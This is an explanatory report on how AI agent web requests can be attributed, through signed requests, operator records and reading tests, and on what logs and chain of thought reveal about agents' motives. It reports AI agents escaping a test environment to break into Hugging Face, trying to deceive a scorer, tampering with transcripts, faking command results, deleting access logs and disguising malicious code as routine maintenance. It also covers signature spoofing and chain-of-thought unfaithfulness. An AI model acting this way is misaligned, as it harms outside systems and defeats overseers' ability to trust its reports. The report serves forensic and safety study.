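OpenAI could confirm that the wiki agents were its own because it keeps records of what its agents do. Most site owners never get such confirmation. They can get better evidence than an ordinary log provides if the client signs its requests with a key that belongs to a known operator, or if someone later looks up the request in the operator's records.

### How a client signs a request

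Web Bot Auth lets bots and agents sign their web requests. It builds on an existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies how Web Bot Auth works. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key. Suppose the water company engineer's assistant comes from a company that owns the domain assistant.example, and the town's website is at town.example. The assistant would request the town's report as follows:

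1. The assistant's maker publishes its public key in a directory at a standard location on assistant.example.
2. The client chooses which parts of the request to sign, and adds the current time and an expiry time.
3. It signs them with the private key and sends the signature along with the request.
4. The town's server reads the domain from the request and fetches the public key, unless it already has a recent copy.
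5. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, checks the signature against the public key, and checks that the signature has not expired.

A simplified version of the request, with a shortened key name and signature, looks like this:

```
GET /water/report-2025.html HTTP/1.1
Host: town.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 ... Chrome/145.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
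Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1773151331; expires=1773151631;
    keyid="k7Qx..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mB3x...:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the key's location. Signature-Input lists what the client signed, which here is the method (GET), the site's name, the path of the page and the assistant's domain. The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, and this signature is valid for five minutes from 14:02:11 on 10 March 2026.

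If someone copied these lines onto a request for a different page, the request would fail the check because the text the server rebuilt would not match the text the client signed. But the client did not sign the user-agent string, so a proxy between the client and the server could change it without invalidating the signature.

The parts of a request that the client signs determine what the signature proves. Meunier and Major allow a client to sign the site's name without the method or path. Anyone who sees such a signature can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Encryption hides the signature from most outsiders, but a proxy that decrypts traffic for the site can read it.

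Content a client uploads also stays unsigned unless the client adds a digest, a short code computed from that content. If an agent edited a wiki with signed requests but no digest, the signature would link the operator to the request but not to the text of the edit.

A server can also credit a request to the wrong operator if it looks up stored keys by key name alone. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at attacker.example and sends the town one honestly signed request, so that the server stores the key. The attacker then sends a request that names assistant.example but signs it with the same key. The server finds a match and credits the request to the assistant's maker, which cannot detect the error because nobody fetched its directory. Meunier and Major require servers to look up the web address and the key together.

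### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key matching a public key published at assistant.example signed the listed parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. If the town already knows which company owns assistant.example, the signature is very strong evidence that the request came from that company or from someone with access to its key. But a stranger could register a similar domain, publish a key there and produce equally valid signatures.

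Signatures avoid two weaknesses of published address lists. Two customers of one cloud provider have different keys even if they share addresses, so one can't pass as the other by copying a user-agent string. A new machine can also sign requests before the operator adds its address to the list.

A thief who steals the private key can sign requests from any machine. The operator can remove the matching public key from its directory, but servers may continue to accept it until their stored copies expire. In Meunier and Major's example directory, copies expire after a day. If a thief steals a key on Monday and the operator removes it at noon on Thursday, some servers may accept the thief's requests until noon on Friday. The scheme gives the operator no way to warn servers sooner. An analyst who reads the log months later will find valid signatures for the whole week and will need the operator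 to say when the key was stolen.

The signature does not identify the model, since the assistant's maker can switch to another company's model and keep the same key. It also does not show who instructed the assistant, because Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or product instead of a person, so every user's requests would normally lead to the same web address.

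When one company hires another to run its browsers, one signature may identify only the browser company. The scheme therefore allows several signatures on a request. In an example by Meunier and Major, Alice's agent signs a request and a remote browser service adds its own signature. The two signatures show that the service forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the service to act for it.

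Double signatures could have helped in the dispute over Perplexity. If BrowserBase and its customers had both signed each request, Cloudflare could have counted the ones with Perplexity's signature. But a client that wants to avoid being blocked by name has no reason to sign.

### Requests without a signature

Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major write that a missing signature gives no information about the sender. This rule makes sense for a request whose user-agent string names Chrome, because people, scripts and most agents would all send it unsigned.

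A missing signature is stronger evidence of forgery if the operator is known to sign every request. An OpenAI engineer told Cloudflare that the company signs all requests from Operator, its browsing agent. Suppose that in practice it signs 999 out of every 1,000, and that an impostor can sign none. A request labelled as coming from Operator is then 1,000 times as likely to be unsigned if an impostor sent it. The share of unsigned requests that are forged also depends on how common forgeries are. If a site receives 100,000 genuine Operator requests and 100 forged ones, about 100 of the genuine requests will also be unsigned, so only about half of the unsigned requests will be forgeries.

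A check can also fail when the signature is genuine. If the operator's directory is offline, a server without a stored key can't verify anything the operator signs. Meunier and Major say servers should record such requests as "unverified" and keep them separate from requests with invalid signatures.

### The standard in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) approved a working group for the scheme on 23 October 2025, according to its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026 and its operating advice by August. In September, the IETF still listed both deadlines with no documents attached.

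According to the revision history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the group adopted Meunier and Major's text on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft that the group can change or drop, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless someone renews it. The standard it builds on, RFC 9421, is finished.

Cloudflare already checks signatures for the bots and agents in its own programmes, although the specification is not final. Meunier and Major note that some deployed clients still send an older form of the Signature-Agent line. Akamai, which like Cloudflare delivers and protects other companies' websites, says it is committed to supporting Web Bot Auth but expects adoption to take time and investment. None of these statements gives the share of automated requests with a valid signature.

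Even if AI companies widely adopted signing, many bots would still send unsigned requests, because scrapers that try to look like ordinary visitors would gain nothing by signing. At a group of publishers, Akamai found eight times as much activity from scrapers flagged by its detection system as from AI bots that identified themselves. Akamai sells bot detection and did not publish the system's error rate, so the figure is only a rough guide.

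### Carrying a user's authority

The working group's charter covers agents that act for people, but it excludes checking who those people are and defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions. Other proposals are meant to give sites some of this information.

KYAPay is an open protocol from the payments company Skyfire. As Akamai describes it, an agent registers and passes an identity check, then receives an encrypted token, a block of data that it sends with each request. The site's bot-management software checks the token and reads its contents, which can include the user the agent is acting for and the payment that user has authorised. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures and uses similar tokens to give shops a customer's identity and payment details.

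A separate token for each user of an assistant would help a site respond to misuse. If one of 10,000 users has the assistant buy up concert tickets for resale, the site can use the token to block only that user. With only the assistant's signature, the site has to block all 10,000 or none.

A site also needs to know that the program making a request for a user is the one the user approved. Many sites use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The program receives an access token, and often anyone who steals the token can use it. A draft from the IETF (2026) would tie the token to a key held by the program and require the program to sign its requests with that key, so a thief would need to steal both the token and the key.

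Delegated authority is good evidence that someone using an account approved the agent. It is weaker evidence that the person intended a particular request, since the agent may have misread the task or followed instructions planted in a web page. The account may also be stolen, or its owner may be working for someone else. If the engineer's token allowed her assistant to read public documents, the town could learn that she had authorised it, but not whether she or her manager had chosen the water report.

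Operators may also publish a file, described in the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), that gives their identity, their agent's purpose, how many requests to expect, and their keys. A signature can show who stated the purpose, but not whether the statement is true.

### Testing whether a language model took part

An operator's signature doesn't show that a language model took part in a visit, because a script can use an agent's key, just as it can log in with a person's password. Xu and Li designed Proof-of-Agentness partly to provide this missing evidence. For their reading test, the site prepares a private library of report templates, questions, names and values. For each test, it uses a new secret random number to choose a template and the facts that go in it. It calculates the correct answer directly from those facts and later compares it with the visitor's.

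The site doesn't need a language model to create a test or check the answer, and doing both took about a third of a millisecond. The visitor has to read the whole report. The eight models in the experiment used an average of 1,647 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, which costs their operators a little money each time.

Accuracy ranged from 85% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash to 100% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, against 21% for the better of the two scripts. A site could ask several questions to make the test more reliable. Suppose it asks five and requires at least four correct answers. If each answer is independent, the weakest model would pass about 84% of the time and the better script about 0.8%:

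P(at least 4 of 5 correct) = 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

Here *p*, the chance of getting one question right, is 0.85 for the model and 0.21 for the script, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is about 100. But an agent would use over 8,000 tokens on the five questions.

If a client used a model to answer one test and then sent 1,000 requests from a script, the test would take fewer than two tokens per request on average. More frequent tests would make such scripting harder but would also slow down honest agents.

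Xu and Li also propose a score from 0 to 100 for a site's confidence that a visitor is an agent. A visitor gets 100 for passing the reading test or for presenting a verified agent identity, such as a valid signature. This conflicts with their argument, because a script with an agent's key would score 100 without using a model. A site that needs evidence of both the operator and the model should record the results of the reading test and the identity check separately.

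### The attacker who copied other people's agents

Signatures and reading tests work only at the time of the visit. Operator records can help afterwards, and they may be the only way to find out who instructed the model. These records include accounts, prompts, the commands the model sent to its tools, and the results.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a 2026 case in which such records let researchers trace an attack beyond two innocent parties. The attacker had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents that write code and run commands, on someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's working folder and gave it to researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis). The folder contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, which documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

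A breached company that traced the attack from its own log would have found the hijacked server's address. An investigator who identified the Claude installation would also have found the wrong person, a software developer whose installation the attacker had copied. The folder held more stolen installations in compressed files, so using stolen installations was probably the attacker's usual method.

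If the developer's copy of Claude had signed its requests with a key stored on the same computer, the attacker could have copied the key too. The attacker's requests would then have carried valid signatures that pointed to the developer's installation.

In the sessions, the attacker often gave the agents instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude then looked for exposed services, wrote code to break into them and collected data. When an agent objected, the attacker usually claimed to be doing authorised security tests. A record of that prompt proves that someone typed the claim, but an investigator would have to ask the target company whether it had authorised a test.

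The researchers could suggest who the attacker was because he carelessly revealed personal details. He asked Claude to help with his résumé, which gave his name, location and education, and in another session he confirmed his home IP address. Together these are much stronger evidence than either alone, since the résumé could have been a friend's and anyone in the household could have used the IP address. From these details and other supporting evidence, the researchers concluded that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa. A more careful attacker might have left the same 1,000 sessions without revealing a name.

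The agents had drafted estimates of what the stolen data was worth and suggested ways to profit from it, but these logs did not show whether the attacker ever profited. The logs would also omit anything he did without the agents.

The files survived because the agents stored their session logs on the machine where they ran. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that several AI coding products leave prompt logs there, and that Talos researchers have collected many of them from malicious users. An intruder who controls the machine may be able to delete or edit these logs. The company that runs the model also receives the prompts, and if it kept them, investigators can compare the two copies.

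### When the operator has not read its own records

An operator can hold the relevant records and still not know what its agents did. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and disclosed it in September. It said reviewing its logs would take months.

The delay is easier to understand as a search problem. The operator can look for one matching request if the portal's owner supplies a time and a page, but when nobody has complained, it has to search for behaviour it may not know how to describe.

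Suppose a company has records of 10 million agent sessions, and an automatic filter marks 1% of them for review. Reading those 100,000 sessions at five minutes each would take 8,333 hours, or about ten weeks for twenty people working full time. They would still miss any incident the filter had not marked.

In the OALABS case, more than 1,000 sessions produced ten reports of policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex. A search for sessions in which the agent had objected would have found at most about 1% of the total, although nearly all the attacker's hacking went through Claude.

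Until a review is complete, an operator's silence about a site is weak evidence that its agents did not visit. If the operator says it searched for a particular request and found nothing, that is better evidence, especially if it explains which records it searched and how long it keeps them. Outsiders may still need an independent check, since the operator chooses what to publish and may prefer not to admit an incident.

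### What stronger identification costs in privacy

Web Bot Auth makes an operator's visits easy to link, because the operator's published web address can stay the same when its keys change. Meunier and Major accept this and say that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use the scheme. They also point out a smaller leak: when a server fetches a key directory, the directory's owner can learn something about which sites check signatures, and when.

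Members of the working group worried that sites would use the information to block useful bots. The minutes of their November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025) record a concern that a site could block Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that checks which prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices. Alissa Cooper was less worried about commercial companies than about independent groups with little money.

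Identifying the user would reveal much more. Akamai argues that a site owner loses a possible customer when an agent visits on someone's behalf, and that information about the user would let the owner contact them. Some users would welcome this, but others use an assistant to read about an illness or a competitor and would not expect the site to learn their names. If the town required user tokens for its public water report, it would collect the names of people who could otherwise read it without logging in.

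Operator records are even more sensitive. The attacker's résumé was among his hacking sessions because he used one agent for both, and honest users also mix work with private matters. An operator can often answer a site's question without disclosing any prompts. The site can supply the time, page and source address, and the operator can confirm or deny that its client made the request. Naming the person who gave the instructions is a separate step, and a court or regulator could decide whether the harm justifies it.

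*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to control bots without naming them. A bot registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the bot belongs to a registered company. The anchor issues an endorsement. When the bot visits a new site, it gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it has an endorsement from that anchor without revealing which endorsement. The site, or a service working with it, then issues the bot a credential for a limited number of requests.

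To stop a bot from collecting extra credentials, the proof includes a code that depends on the endorsement, the site and the current period. A bot that applies to the same site twice in one period gets the same code, so the site can refuse the second application without knowing who sent it. The bot's codes differ between sites, so the sites cannot use them to track it.

| What a site can do | Named signature | Anonymous credential |
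|---|---|---|
| Limit one bot's requests | Yes | Yes |
| Link a bot's separate visits | Yes | No |
| Block one named bot | Yes | No |
| Audit what one bot did | Yes | No |

The entries in the last column cover only what the credential itself allows. A site might still recognise the bot by its IP address or browser settings. The anonymous scheme would have been little use for attributing the wiki edits, since it could have shown at most that some approved bot had made them.

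The working group's July 2026 agenda gave each approach 40 minutes (IETF, 2026). Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has not yet had much security analysis. The design also depends on how carefully anchors check applicants, because if registration is easy, one operator can obtain many credentials and exceed the limit meant for a single bot.

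## Why requests do not reveal a model's reasoning

A signature or an operator's records can settle who sent a request. To learn why it went out, an analyst needs other evidence. Suppose the town's log contains these three requests from one visitor:

```
14:02:11  GET /water/
14:02:15  GET /water/report-2025.html
14:02:19  GET /water/report-2024.html
```

At least three clients could have sent them:

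- An agent working for the water company's engineer opened both reports to compare lead levels.
- An agent working for a journalist opened them to see whether the same laboratory had signed both.
- A script requested the first three addresses on a list that a programmer wrote last year, pausing four seconds after each.

Timing or mouse movements might distinguish a script from an agent, as in the classification experiments, but not these two agents from each other if they run the same model in the same framework. The agents differ in their instructions and their chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action), and the server receives neither.

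### Machines that look the same from outside

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines its output. For a web client, the server's responses are the inputs and the client's requests are the outputs.

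Suppose client A has one state and always answers a page by requesting the next one. Client B does the same, but also switches between two states to track whether it has read an odd or even number of pages. They work differently inside but send the same requests whatever the server returns, so no experiment from outside can tell them apart.

A log is weaker evidence than a complete set of experiments, because it records only the responses that the server happened to give. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, other machines would have produced the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. For example, an analyst with a log of only forty page requests can't tell A from a client that copies A for forty pages and then behaves differently.

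The number of untested cases grows quickly with each request. Suppose the server can answer each request with a page, an error or a redirect. The server sends two responses before the third request in the town's log, so there are 3² = 9 possible combinations. The log covers one of them. Before the fortieth request there are 3³⁹ possible combinations, or about 4 quintillion.

Moore also showed that machines are much easier to tell apart when their size is limited. If two machines have at most *n* states each and differ in some way that an outsider could detect, 2*n* − 1 inputs are enough to reveal the difference, or three server responses for two-state clients. But a language model's next output depends on all the text in its context, so each possible text may count as a separate state. With 50,000 possible tokens and room for 100,000 of them, the number of possible texts has about 470,000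 digits, which makes 2*n* − 1 too large to be useful in practice.

Moore's machines are also predictable, while language models usually choose among likely words at random, so the engineer's agent might open the 2024 report first if she ran it again with the same instructions. An experimenter therefore needs many visits to compare how often clients take each action.

### One behaviour and many goals

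A complete record of a client's behaviour would still leave its goals open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an explanation of behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function *R*, which describes what the agent wants. The other is a planner *p*, which describes how the agent turns what it wants into actions. The pair explains the observed policy π, the agent's rule for what to do in every situation, if

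*p*(*R*) = π

Many pairs satisfy this equation. Four of them would account for the town's log:

| Goal | Way of pursuing it |
|---|---|
| Compare the lead levels | Chooses sensible steps |
| Send exactly these three requests | Always chooses the best action |
| Avoid sending these three requests | Always chooses the worst action |
| None | Follows a fixed rule |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an analyst can't rule out the last three, silly as they look, by preferring the simplest explanation. These pairs are close to the simplest possible, because describing each one takes little more than describing the behaviour itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as the third row does to the second, also adds almost nothing to the description's length.

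One paper on inferring what people want from what they do, given that people make mistakes, concludes that an observer has to bring in assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply. For example, the observer might assume that a person who loses at chess was probably trying to win.

### What tests and background knowledge can rule out

People usually infer one another's goals well enough to cooperate, because they know a great deal about other people and see them in many situations. An analyst can also use background knowledge and observations from many situations to infer a client's goals.

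Suppose the client visits the town's site every month, and the site owner considers the three explanations above equally likely. The owner copies the 2024 lead levels into the 2025 report and leaves the old report where it was. The agent comparing lead levels now rarely needs the old report, so it requests that report only 20% of the time. The agent checking signatures still requests it 90% of the time, and the script always does.

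The next month, the owner moves the 2024 report to a new address and updates the link. The agents get the address from the link. Each agent is as likely to look for the report as it was the month before, and one that looks for it finds it 95% of the time. The script requests the old address and gets an error.

| Explanation | At first | After the client still requests the old report | After it follows the new link |
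|---|---|---|---|
| Compare lead levels | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Check signatures | 33% | 43% | 95% |
| Fixed script | 33% | 48% | 0% |

The two tests rule out this script and make the signature explanation about 20 times as likely as the one about lead levels. But an agent archiving every report, or checking them for spelling mistakes, would also have passed both tests. The owner has learned that the client follows links and probably needs something from the 2024 report, which may be enough to decide whether to block it.

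Background knowledge can rule out some explanations. For example, if the operator publishes the client's code, an analyst can check whether it contains a fixed list of addresses. Such checks are of little use for an old log if the client never returns, and none of them shows the steps by which a model arrived at a request.

### The Hugging Face intrusion from outside

Several groups explained the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from different evidence, so traces of the attack can be compared with internal records. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

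Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) drew on a log of more than 17,000 events. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it could not tell which language model powered the agents, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly available one without safeguards. The disclosure gave no motive for the attack.

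OpenAI (2026) gave the first explanation on 21 July, after identifying the agents as its own. It said the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to get the test solutions. OpenAI called these findings preliminary and did not list the records it based them on.

Hugging Face came to the same view in a timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days from its own platform logs and logs recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. Hugging Face believed that the agents had come to steal the solutions, and it presented this as an inference.

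Threat-intelligence researchers writing in SC Media had a third kind of record, the files that the agents had left in two public repositories. They retrieved 510 of the 544 files, which covered eight and a half hours of the attack. They too concluded that the agents were cheating on a test. But the agents' tools could do far more than a search for solutions required, and the researchers wrote that nothing in the files distinguished the toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims.

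One set of recovered files came from an earlier evaluation of an AI agent. It included the transcript of the agent's session and the feedback from the program that checked its work. An attacker who wanted solutions would have had a reason to copy the transcript, and one who wanted to know how the test was marked would have had a reason to copy the feedback. The agents copied both together, so even certainty that the copying took place barely helps to distinguish the two motives (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

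### What the transcripts added

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI with internal records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from an improvised message board where about 1,200 agents exchanged information. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

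Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, which required knowing how it worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and "seemed primarily motivated by" it, more than by a wish to steal answers.

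The agents were wrong about the scorer, and their mistake helped cause the attack. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. Someone who had only the requests to Hugging Face would see agents searching for test material and would naturally assume that they lacked the answers.

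To study the reasons more closely, the investigators took the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had AI agents label the reasons in each transcript. One transcript could have several labels:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
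| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two labels applied to 97 and 89 agents, so at least 86 agents had both. When the AI had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. Even that division is unclear, because an agent might want another agent's record to learn about the scorer.

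The investigators say they had no time to check the labels in detail. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that its output often reflected the point of view of the agent being analyzed, and they could not rule out that this output had misled them.

The ranking would survive a moderate number of labelling mistakes. If every mistake was to label an agent that was mainly looking for solutions as trying to understand the scorer, the two groups would be equal, at 45 each, only if the AI had mislabelled 15 of the 45 agents looking for solutions, or one in three.

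OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes the agents differently. OpenAI wrote that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and used Hugging Face as an example of stealing a solution. The company had also reviewed chain of thought, from millions of training and test runs, and the METR and Redwood investigation had informed its analysis. The descriptions may differ because OpenAI was describing a general habit it wanted to train out of its models, while the outside investigators were asking why agents had joined one particular attack. Both groups had access to chain of thought, but they gave different weight to the same two motives.

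### Comparing tasks without reading thoughts

Some of the best evidence about what set off the agents' behaviour came from comparing tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

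This comparison uses the same method as the site owner's tests, with 898 variations instead of two. It is strong evidence that very hard or impossible tasks led agents to the board. An analyst could find the pattern without reading any chain of thought, but would need the operator's record of which agent had which task. The comparison also doesn't show what the agents hoped to find on Hugging Face.

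OpenAI later built a test that measures how often a model breaks into outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. The outside investigators could not run such tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

### Requests that never went out

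A log contains only what a client did, so an analyst can't use it to find actions that an agent considered and rejected. In one case that Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent was able to email the owner of a private dataset and proposed on the message board that it ask for access. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving something away), and the first agent dropped the plan. The owner received nothing, just as if no agent had thought of writing.

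The investigators also searched every transcript for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking. They found between three and six, and none of them did. Some wrote that reporting it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do so. In Hugging Face's logs, those agents would look the same as the hundreds that never considered it.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators could read this in the agents' reasoning, whereas an outside analyst might guess that a capable model would know it had no permission.

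### Whether the agents meant to hide

Actions that conceal evidence are especially hard to interpret from outside. In a separate case, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security examined how OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites, including sites run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the agents created temporary email inboxes and private accounts on Urlquery, a service that scans websites for malware, and then deleted access logs or made them inaccessible.

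Pippa Thompson, co-founder of Asymmetric Security, told the Financial Times it was "possible" that the agents were deliberately covering their tracks. But the firm could not establish whether the agents had intended to hide anything, as the headline's "hid" implies, or were working around the limits of a test. An agent that cannot open a site directly might use a scanning service to read it, and might delete its results because its instructions told it to clean up.

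The Hugging Face transcripts suggest that an agent may also hide something from a program without having people in mind. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. In every case they saw, the agent cited the automated scorer as the reason in its chain of thought. The agents also often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. OpenAI likewise reports little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. A deleted log could be consistent with an attempt to hide something from a program or from people.

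The investigators of the German wiki edits faced the same limit. They write on collusion.wiki that chain of thought would probably provide much more evidence about the agents' motives and strategy. They say the agents "colluded", which they define as cooperating to gain an advantage in a way the developers had not intended. The posts and the restrictions on the task can support that claim without showing whether any agent thought of it as cheating.

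### Text inside requests

The text in a request can also reveal what an agent is trying to do. A search for "lead limits drinking water" reveals more about a task than the order of three page requests does, and an agent may describe its goal in a posted message. In May 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent that needed a protein database left a note on a shared server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" A reader could tell from the note which file the agent was looking for without seeing the agent's chain of thought.

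Agents posted to the Hugging Face message board by creating folders named with the text of each message, so anyone with a record of those requests could read the discussion. The investigators could use the messages to follow the projects and see which agents gave assignments and which accepted them.

An agent writes messages for a reader, and its account of its own actions can be false. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under the description "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge", which sounds like routine maintenance. A site owner who relied on that description would have misunderstood the change. An AI that the investigators used to summarise the agent's transcript also did not state explicitly that the change was malicious.

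Messages can also be accurate when written and later become outdated. Agent 49903 posted a proposal on the board for an experiment that would reveal details of the scorer, and several other agents tried it. When its own turn came, 49903 wrote in its chain of thought that the risk to its task was too high for the likely benefit, and it removed its experiment minutes before submitting its answer. Someone who saw only the proposal would probably assume that 49903 had run the experiment too.

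Even honest messages can be hard to understand without context. The word PHASEONE appeared throughout the board, and the investigators at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

### Topics that leak through encryption

When someone uses a chatbot, their device exchanges encrypted data with the model's provider. The website never receives this traffic. The user's internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can't read it but can record the size and timing of each packet. Many chatbots send their answers a few words at a time, so packet sizes and timing partly depend on the text and can reveal something about it.

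McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers to recognise a conversation's topic from this pattern. They tested 28 language models with questions about money laundering mixed in with unrelated ones. For many of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find between 5% and 20% of the money-laundering conversations without a false alarm, even with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic.

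This is a serious leak for anyone who asks a chatbot about a crime or an illness, but it reveals the subject of the conversation, not the reasoning in it. A lawyer, a novelist and a money launderer might all ask the same question, and the model might reach the same answer by different steps. The method also requires access to the network between the user and the provider, so the town could not apply it to its own log.

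### How far to trust chain of thought

The agents' chain of thought is the best evidence of their reasons in the Hugging Face case, but a model writes that text and can leave out something that affected its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

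When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left the hint out, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit errors in how their answers were scored. They exploited the errors more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

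A model's mention of a hint is much better evidence about whether the hint influenced it than the absence of a mention. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where the hint influenced it and in 1% of the cases where it didn't. A mention then multiplies the odds of influence by 25 (0.25 ÷ 0.01), while if the model doesn't mention the hint, the odds are multiplied by about 0.76 (0.75 ÷ 0.99), which lowers them by only about a quarter.

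Both models date from early 2025, and the questions were short enough that a model could often answer without writing out its steps. An agent that works for days on a hard task has to record its plans, and much of that record ends up in its chain of thought. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face case were "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about their attempts to deceive the scorer. It would be a mistake to apply the 25% figure to them directly. The small number of agents that wrote about evading human detection also calls for caution, because the text would not show whether others had left it out.

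The transcripts were also incomplete. Resets had wiped parts of many of them, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked the recorded result of a command, though only in small and obvious tests. Readers outside OpenAI have less evidence than the investigators did, because the company limited direct quotations from the chain of thought to thirty and the published report paraphrases other passages.

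A chain of thought may also become less useful from one model to the next. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from records like its chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an older model mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it mattered, and a newer one in only 10% (these figures are illustrative and do not come from tests of Astra). The ratio for a silence would rise from 0.76 to 0.91, and an investigator who found nothing suspicious in the newer model's chain of thought would have learned almost nothing.
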